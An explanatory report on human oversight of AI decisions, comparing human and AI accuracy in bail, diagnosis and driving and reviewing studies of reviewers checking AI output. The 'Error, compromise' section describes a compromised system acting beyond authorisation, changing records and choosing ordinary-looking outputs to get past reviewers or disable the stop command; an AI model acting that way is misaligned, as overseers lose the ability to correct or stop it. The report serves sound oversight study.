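# Human oversight of high-stakes AI decisions: accuracy, cost and the risk of a compromised system

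## What does keeping a human in the loop mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people supervise an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Banks use AI systems to assess loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and armed forces use automated systems to intercept missiles. An organisation that hands over such decisions must choose whether people will approve each one, watch the system at work, or check its record afterwards. In everyday use, "keeping a human in the loop" covers all of these arrangements, but strictly it means that no decision takes effect until a person approves it.

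*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, developed jointly by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Under this definition, an organisation deliberately assigns particular people to monitor the system's operation and output and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The researchers judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature on a form does not by itself show that oversight is effective.

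### From the system's proposal to the action

In one of their examples, a patient arrives at an emergency department with a possible bleed in the brain. An AI tool analyses the CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. This output is the proposal, and the action comes when clinicians treat the patient or send them home. A person can be involved at five points in this process.

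A person can give advice before the system produces its output. The emergency doctor might enter the patient's symptoms, which the tool uses along with the image. The doctor informs the result but has no control over it.

One way to keep a human in the loop is to have a person approve the system's decisions. A radiologist, for example, reads the images, compares them with the tool's flags, and either signs the report or changes it. Changing it is an override, which means that the reviewer (the person who checks the system's decision) replaces that decision with another. Gaube and colleagues divide this work into four steps: monitoring the output, assessing the risk to the patient, deciding whether to act, and intervening.

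A person can monitor the tool and veto its decisions. Suppose the hospital lets the tool reorder the queue of waiting scans by itself, while a radiologist watches the queue and can move a patient back up.

Auditing happens after decisions have been made. In the example, a senior radiologist reviews past diagnoses, and clinical safety officers look for drift, a change in the tool's accuracy over time. An audit comes too late for the patients already diagnosed, but it may protect later ones because a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the vendor. Audits also find problems that a reviewer working case by case will probably miss, such as slightly lower accuracy for one group of patients, which isn't visible in any single scan.

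Finally, a person can hear appeals. A patient the hospital sent home might come back and ask for a second reading. This only works for people who notice the mistake, are well enough to complain and have a reason to, so a borrower who got a loan by mistake will not appeal.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how these places relate to a single decision.

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, if a bank's system recommends refusing a loan, the refusal goes out only after a loan officer confirms it.

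A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles unless the operator stops it.

A human is out of the loop when the system acts with no person approving or watching individual decisions. For example, a hospital's monitoring system decides which bedside readings trigger an alarm, and no nurse looks at the rest.

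| Where the person stands | When | If the person does nothing | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | Before the system decides | The system decides without the advice | Out of the loop |
| Approving | Between the decision and the action | Nothing takes effect | In the loop |
| Watching with a veto | While the system acts | The action goes ahead | On the loop |
| Auditing | After the action | The fault may recur | Out of the loop, unless someone also approves or watches |
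| Hearing appeals | After the affected person objects | The decision stands | Out of the loop, unless someone also approves or watches |

If the person says nothing, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. If a bank's system sends out refusals after ten minutes unless an officer objects, the officer is on the loop, even if the bank describes the role differently. Which default is safer depends on the decision. Waiting for approval delays a loan applicant by a day or so, but it may do a bleeding patient serious harm, and it can leave an air-defence battery exposed to attack.

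*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for any active involvement in which people guide or correct outputs in real time. It adds a third model, "human in command", in which people keep ultimate authority over a system and its objectives. One of its examples of this model is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. Under the stricter definition, that researcher is a human in the loop.

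They also propose matching the oversight model to the risk, with humans approving or correcting decisions where the stakes are medium or high and supervising from on the loop where they are low, as in processing reports of non-serious side effects. That is a reasonable starting point for a hospital or a bank. It fits the air-defence battery badly, because the stakes there are very high but the operator may still be on the loop, as missiles leave little time to approve anything. The need for speed can therefore determine the oversight model before anyone has weighed the risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that review causes delay and may get in the way in medical emergencies.

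Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most widely backed assessment of AI risk. They consider it important for AI agents to work with people where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing. But they call a human in the loop "often impractical" because some decisions come too fast, human bias and error can compound the system's own, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

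### When oversight is real

A person can stand in any of the five places and still be unable to change the outcome. The work that Gaube and colleagues build on most directly is Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. It starts from the purpose of oversight, which the paper takes to be reducing risk, and asks what a person would need in order to do that. The answer has four parts:

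- causal power: the person can actually change what the system does or what comes of it;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control: the person can choose that action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

For an organisation setting up a review desk, keeping a human in the loop means that the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to stop an AI system's action, and is awake and willing to do so.

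Authority is the easiest to fake. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody takes the reviewer's objections into account. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. How much authority is enough depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. In offices the obstacle is more often social. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarises guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. One condition in the guidance is that operators can act independently "without fear of repercussions". Gaube and colleagues likewise find that whether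 a reviewer can intervene depends partly on their willingness and on the economic cost and reputational harm of stepping in.

On information, the 2026 framework improves on the earlier work by separating whether the relevant signs are available to the reviewer, whether the reviewer notices them, and whether the reviewer interprets them correctly. One of its worked cases is an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The system transcribes applicants' answers before rating them, and the transcription is less accurate when the sound is poor, and worse again when the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager who sees only a score of 41 cannot tell whether the candidate was weak or the microphone was bad. The framework's remedy is a warning tool that shows the manager each applicant's sound quality and transcription error rate. This makes the signs available,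 but the manager still has to notice them and know what they mean.

Time is not one of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, because it affects whether those conditions are met. A reviewer with a few seconds per case cannot learn enough to judge it, and if the override is open for only a fraction of a second, the reviewer also loses the power to act. In a hypothetical version of the hiring case, 300 applicants each record ten minutes of answers. A manager would need 50 hours to watch everything, which would remove much of the reason for buying the system.

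Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition for much the same reason. A competent reviewer is more likely to know what to do and to do it, so competence helps meet the conditions but isn't a separate one. In practice, oversight is hard without it. A physician with long experience of a disease, for example, is better able to spot a wrong diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who rely on an AI system get less practice at the task and may lose the expertise they need to oversee the system.

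Attention and willingness are harder to write into a procedure. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles through an uneventful day will lose focus, and Sterz and colleagues blame the job rather than the person. Conflicting duties also undermine oversight. A manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfair scores may find that the correction means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Accountability may sharpen attention by making reviewers explain themselves, but a reviewer who has to file a report after every override, and none after an approval, has a reason to approve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but acknowledges that design may not stop someone with bad ones.

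Sterz and colleagues hold that three of the four conditions, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, are together enough to make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, a reviewer who lacks any of the three is not responsible, even if they signed off on the decision. Organisations may blame the reviewer anyway. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people hold responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe how clinicians can become scapegoats for failures that began in the system.

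How much of each condition is enough remains an open question. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on context. The EDPS (2026) checklist for public bodies similarly asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. The conditions help identify oversight that cannot work, but they don't show how often a reviewer who meets them all will catch a bad decision. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the problem to the other. That is useful, but they tested their own framework only on paper and did not count the harms it prevented.

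A more basic objection is that, for some work, the conditions cannot all be met at once. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that human review makes sense for narrow tools but is "conceptually incoherent" for many tasks now proposed for general-purpose AI, such as summarising a body of documents. A reviewer can properly verify a fluent analysis only by redoing it, which cancels the labour saved, so on this view an organisation benefits from the automation only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

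"Incoherent" seems too strong, although the trade-off is real. Checking work often takes less time than producing it. A reviewer can compare a quotation with its source much faster than they could write the summary. But omissions are slow to check. To confirm a bleed that the tool has flagged, a radiologist looks at one region of the scan, whereas to confirm that an unflagged scan is clean, she has to read all of it. The objection is therefore strongest for the cases that a system passes as unremarkable, which may well be most cases.

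### Error, compromise and what remains

The problem discussed so far is a system that makes mistakes. A system can also be under the control of the wrong people, and the two problems need different terms.

An error is a wrong decision by a system that is working as built. For example, the scan tool misses a faint bleed because its training data included few faint bleeds.

A system is compromised when it serves an attacker or acts outside what its operator authorised. For example, someone might have altered the scan tool so that it reports certain patients as healthy, or the tool might have begun to change records without permission.

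A safeguard is any person, rule or technical limit that prevents a bad decision or reduces its harm. The radiologist is one, and so is a rule against sending a patient with a head injury home based only on the tool's output.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a way to reduce the residual risk that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Human reviewers don't eliminate all of it either, and they can add risk by overriding correct decisions.

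Whether a person improves decisions when the system works as built is therefore a separate question from whether a person limits the harm when someone has compromised it. Good evidence on one question may be of little use in answering the other. When an uncompromised system errs, nobody has arranged its mistakes to get past the reviewer, and its confidence scores and logs usually help show where it went wrong. An attacker can choose outputs that look ordinary and may control the screen the reviewer relies on. The reviewer then loses reliable information first, and also loses the power to stop the system if the stop command runs through it. Gaube and colleagues include spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's tasks, but also note that attackers can target the oversight arrangements themselves.

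Conversely, a bank might find that its loan officers don't improve the accuracy of a system that is working properly, but still want to keep them because a thief who took control of the system could steal only as fast as the officers approved loans.

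## Are people or AI systems more accurate at high-stakes decisions?

A reviewer can improve a system's decisions only if the reviewer is sometimes right when the system is wrong. Comparing people and machines working alone on the same task helps show how likely that is. How well they perform together is a separate question, because checking an answer is different work from producing one. Psychologists began making these comparisons in the 1950s, using simple formulas rather than AI, and researchers have since extended them to bail, medical diagnosis and driving.

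### Experts against formulas

In the classic study design, a clinician reads a patient's file, perhaps after an interview, and predicts an outcome, such as whether the patient will relapse. A formula predicts the same outcome by multiplying each of a few facts from the file by a fixed weight and adding the results. The researchers then check both predictions against what happened.

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues collected 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. In one count, the formulas were clearly more accurate in just under half of the studies, about as many showed no clear difference, and the clinicians were more accurate in eight. Depending on how large a difference was counted, formulas were more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. On average, the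 formulas were about 10% more accurate. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the patient, even though interviews are supposed to be where human judgment adds most.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research, and reports "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods than for clinical judgment. Where the two are equally accurate and cost matters, a statistical formula is still the better choice because it is far cheaper to run than a clinic.

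One likely reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same file every time, while a tired clinician may not. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started this line of research in 1954, also described the strongest case for human judgment. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday can make a better prediction. Organisations hope reviewers will spot exceptions like this, but Grove's results suggest that experts who depart from the formula are often wrong to do so.

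### Bail, and the outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on predicting whether the defendant will miss the court date or commit a crime if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict, mainly from the current charge and the criminal record, who would fail to appear in court. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

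This is easy to measure, but it is harder to say whether the algorithm would have done better overall, because the outcome is known only for defendants whom a judge released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and jails 30. Court records show that 14 of the 70 miss their court date. An algorithm would have released 10 of the 30 who were jailed, but nobody knows how many of those 10 would have come to court. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same charge and record could make the algorithm look safer than it is, because the judge may have jailed them for something the file leaves out, such as a remark about leaving the state.

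Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The method has three steps:

1. Take the defendants whom lenient judges released, all of whom have known outcomes.
2. Let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, riskiest first, until the jailing rate matches that of a stricter judge.
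3. Compare the crime that remains with the crime among the people whom the stricter judge released.

In this test, the algorithm only adds people to jail, so the researchers never have to guess what a jailed person would have done if released. They found that stricter judges seemed to pick defendants to jail from across the whole range of risk, rather than jailing the next-riskiest. If these judges had followed the predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2% as many people, or a 75.8% larger reduction at the same detention rate.

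The study's best-known result comes from a broader simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and the court jails those at the top. The researchers estimated that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or that the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" in these figures mostly means failing to appear in court. The simulation requires assumptions about the people whom judges jailed, so its estimates are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

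Another objection is that judges may have aims that the algorithm's score leaves out. A judge may correctly predict that a defendant is high-risk and release her anyway, because she has small children or the charge is trivial. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the value of these tools depends on being clear about what the decision is for, but they still think prediction is a large part of the problem. They trained a model to imitate the judges and concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the paper, write elsewhere that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's treatment of similar cases varies from day to day.

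This result can't be generalized to every risk score that courts use. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in several US jurisdictions, is right in only slightly more than 65% of cases. The simulation also assumes that the court follows the ranking, but real judges are free to depart from it.

Selective labels affect other decisions too, such as lending. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so the only mistakes it can count are loans that weren't repaid.

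### Diagnosis on paper and in the emergency department

Many studies of AI diagnosis use written cases. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis writes up the patient's history and test results, usually to teach other doctors. These cases are hard, but the doctor has already decided which facts matter.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran five experiments with o1-preview, a language model from OpenAI. The model listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ranked it first in 52%. On five cases about what to do next for the patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual reference works. The model's lead was less certain on six older diagnostic cases. Its median score was 97% and the doctors' was 74%, but the 95% confidence interval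 for the difference (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) ran from slightly below zero to 41 percentage points.

Microsoft's test is a little closer to practice because the system has to ask for its information. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) starts with a short description of the patient, then chooses questions and orders tests, each with an estimated cost. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it diagnosed 83.2% of 304 journal cases correctly, while generalist doctors were right 36.1% of the time. On 325 emergency cases from a research database, the system was right 80.3% of the time and the doctors 46.8%.

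The doctors scored 36.1% on cases that journals published because they are baffling, so the figure does not show how often generalists misdiagnose their usual patients. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these cases to a specialist. The score also depends on what help the doctors are allowed. They could look things up in this version of the test. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes an earlier version in which they could not, and they averaged 20%. In the test, another AI model played the patient by retrieving details from the case file, so the doctors did not have to deal with patients who are frightened, forget a symptom or answer a different question from the one asked.

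The strongest part of Brodeur and colleagues' study used real patients' records. They took 76 cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and gave a later model, o1, the text in the record at three moments. Two attending physicians read the same records. Two others graded all the diagnoses without being able to tell which came from the model.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
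|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages give the share of cases with an exact or very close diagnosis. At triage, the model reached such a diagnosis for 51 patients, and the two physicians did so for 42 and 38. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contains the least information. By admission, it led the better physician by two patients, less than the gap between the two physicians.

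The model still did well on real records, which lack the tidy editing of written cases, but moving from records to patients would be a bigger change. The model relied on what a nurse and a doctor had observed, asked and thought important enough to write down. It had no access to the patient's colour, breathing or level of distress. Both physicians also had only the records, so the comparison is fair between readers of records but shows little about a doctor at the bedside. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first and who can go home, which depends only partly on a correct diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, said in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

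Newer models have since replaced o1, and the researchers expect them to do at least as well. But neither study followed patients to find out whether acting on the AI's diagnosis would have left them healthier. Microsoft plans a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

### Driverless taxis against human drivers

In driving, unlike in diagnosis, machines already do the whole job in public, and researchers can count the crashes. Almost all of the good evidence is about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. This evidence gives an on-road average for one company's cars, and other companies' cars may do better or worse.

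Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with a human benchmark in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They calculated the benchmark from police-reported crashes and the miles people drove in the same areas. They found that the driverless cars had 79% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury or worse. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

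Waymo has an interest in the result, so an independent check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that also crash-tests ordinary cars, published one in 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* used crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, during which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Operators of automated vehicles must report even a scraped undercarriage, but people seldom call the police about those (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The IIHS researchers therefore read each crash narrative and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

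That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. If human drivers fail to report some crashes that a reasonable person would report, the method understates their crash rate and the true gap is wider.

A standard 95% interval for a count of 64 runs from about 49 to 82, which puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%, so the robotaxis still clearly did better. The uncertainty grows quickly for worse crashes, and Waymo itself says that its result for serious injuries rests on a small number of events. If human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had two, the estimated reduction would be 85%, but the interval would run from about 44% to 98%.

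There is even less evidence on deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so people would be expected to have fewer than one over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. Quartz (2026) reports company figures for more than 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injury. Average drivers would be expected to have only two or three fatal crashes over that distance, which is too few to settle whether automated driving reduces deaths.

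The choice of human benchmark can affect the result as much as the cars' performance does. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a national average of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate of 1.28 with that figure would give a reduction of 39% instead of 68%. That comparison would be wrong because the national average includes long stretches of quiet rural road and counts a two-car collision once, while IIHS counts each car involved.

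The average human driver may be too weak a standard for comparison, because the average includes drunk drivers and fifteen-year-old cars without automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that tested the effect of newer cars, using 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features. Better cars therefore explain very little of the gap. A comparison with sober, rested professional drivers would be stricter, and is arguably the right one for a taxi company.

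Waymo is the only operator whose crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise vehicles and 10 for Zoox, but only Waymo's mileage was available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, which does not require mileage but cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

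### How an accuracy figure can mislead

Most of these results are averages, and an organisation deciding whether to remove a reviewer needs to know what an average can hide.

Rare events are the simplest case. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 head scans and 100 of them show a bleed. Software that labels every scan "no bleed" is right 99% of the time but useless, because it misses every bleed. The table compares it with two tools that analyze the scans, and counts a missed bleed as 100 times worse than a false alarm.

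| Tool | Bleeds missed | Clean scans flagged | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no bleed" | 100 | 0 | 99% | 10,000 |
| Tool A | 40 | 60 | 99% | 4,060 |
| Tool B | 5 | 495 | 95% | 995 |

Tool B makes five times as many mistakes as Tool A but does about a quarter of the harm. The weight of 100 is an assumption, but Tool B does less harm as long as a missed bleed is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless flag. Choosing the better tool therefore requires a judgment about how much worse a missed bleed is, which no accuracy test can determine.

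*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and formulas largely to where each sets the threshold for calling a patient ill. A doctor who sends more healthy people for tests may look less accurate but miss fewer cases of disease.

Rare outcomes also distort measures of agreement. Two physicians graded the test plans that o1-preview proposed and agreed on 113 of 130, or 87%. But nearly all the plans got the same top grade, so two people assigning grades at random in those proportions would have agreed about 82% of the time. The physicians' kappa, a measure that corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26.

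A low average error rate can also hide a few very expensive mistakes. Suppose staff at a firm make 100 mistakes in 10,000 payments, and each mistake costs $500, for a total of $50,000. An AI system makes only ten mistakes in the same number of payments, but one of them sends $1 million to the wrong account. That mistake alone costs the firm twenty times as much as all the staff's mistakes combined. A trial on 1,000 of the payments would have only about a one in ten chance of including it.

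There are signs of this in the real studies. In Brodeur and colleagues' work, o1-preview scored far above doctors for the quality of its written reasoning but was not significantly better at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which may kill a patient if a doctor overlooks them. Waymo has a low crash rate but has also had several recalls and federal inquiries into particular incidents, according to CBT News. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which affects one car, a software fault may be in every car in the fleet.

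Finally, a system's accuracy can change when conditions differ from those in the test. Suppose a scan tool is right on 96% of images from new scanners and 80% from old ones. In a trial where nine images in ten come from new scanners, it scores 94.4%. In a hospital where half the images come from old scanners, the same tool scores 88% and makes more than twice as many mistakes. Waymo's results also vary by city. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that San Francisco's weaker figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Even so, a company that wants to run these cars in a snowy city cannot assume the 68% figure will hold there.

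### Which tasks favour which

The evidence that AI outperforms people is strongest for driverless taxis on mapped city streets, because it comes from real operation and an independent body has confirmed it. The evidence is next strongest for using records to predict outcomes that later become known, such as relapse or a missed court date. Formulas have a smaller advantage there, but it has held up across half a century of studies. Language models now also beat doctors at diagnosing from text, which is good evidence for using one as a second opinion but weak evidence for letting it treat patients.

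People probably still have an advantage when the AI system doesn't receive the deciding facts, as when a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest. Brodeur and colleagues cite studies in which current models reason less well over images and sounds than over text. But the case for a human advantage here rests mostly on what the models lack. None of these studies measured how a doctor at the bedside compares with a model, and Grove's finding about interviews is a reason not to assume the doctor would do better.

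No fair comparison between people and AI systems exists for some of the most serious decisions. Lenders do not learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles for anyone to conclude much about their death rate. The comparison may be hardest for the use of force, because a soldier may never find out if a target was really a threat, even after firing.

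## Does a human reviewer catch an AI system's mistakes?

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether a scan shows a bleed. The system is right 90% of the time, and the doctor who reviews its answers would be right 80% of the time on her own. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to misread a scan that the AI got wrong than any other scan. Out of 100 scans, the expected results are as follows.

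| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 26 scans, and the doctor is right about 8 of them, or 31%. A referee who always knew which of the two to believe would get 98 scans right, failing only on the two where both are wrong. A doctor who always follows her own judgment gets 80 right, ten fewer than the AI alone. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would get 85 right on average.

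On a yes-or-no question, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the doctor improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right. Her answer is right in less than a third of disagreements, so she can't improve on the AI by overriding it every time she disagrees. She has to pick out the cases in which the AI is probably wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers who study oversight, uses the same two accuracy figures in discussing how often doctors could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

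### What a hundred experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments, with 370 comparisons, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

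They measured the differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). On average, AI advice helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

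The average covers two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team found both results with the same experimental set-up. In sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that this pattern occurs because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

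Results also varied by type of task. There was a loss when people chose between fixed options, which is what most reviewers do (g = −0.27), and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). With only 34 comparisons, though, the gain taken by itself could be due to chance.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's language models. Many participants were students or people recruited online rather than professionals, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. The finding about relative skill is probably more useful to an organisation now. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more reviewers will be less accurate than the AI they check, as the hotel-review readers were.

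Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this view of human reviewers is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the studies told participants the correct answer after each case, which reviewers need in order to learn when to trust the AI.

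In the studies with feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in those without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but both estimates are compatible with no effect. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, feedback was associated with a gain (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48) and its absence with a clear loss (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways, and Berger and colleagues describe their result as only a correlation.

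Feedback may also be less effective at work than in the laboratory. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system wrongly classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not. Physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results, which showed that the treatment worked equally well in both groups. They still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

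### Doctors with good advice and bad advice

The best trials with professionals are in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference works alone or those works plus a language model. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone did much better than either group, a result that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls "sobering for proponents of human–AI collaboration".

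One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to question a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. This time the doctors clearly improved. A third trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), tested doctors on difficult kidney cases with suggestions from GPT-5.

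| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different scoring, so figures can be compared only within a row. In each row the AI alone did best, although the gap in Everett and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. In the nephrology trial, the doctors improved only about half as much as they would have by copying the AI's answers.

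Part of the reason is that professionals sometimes give an AI system too little weight. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays underweighted the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues call this tendency automation neglect.

A reviewer who ignores good advice could still be a useful safeguard if she also rejected bad advice. Several trials have tested this by giving doctors advice the researchers knew was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

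| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists went wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

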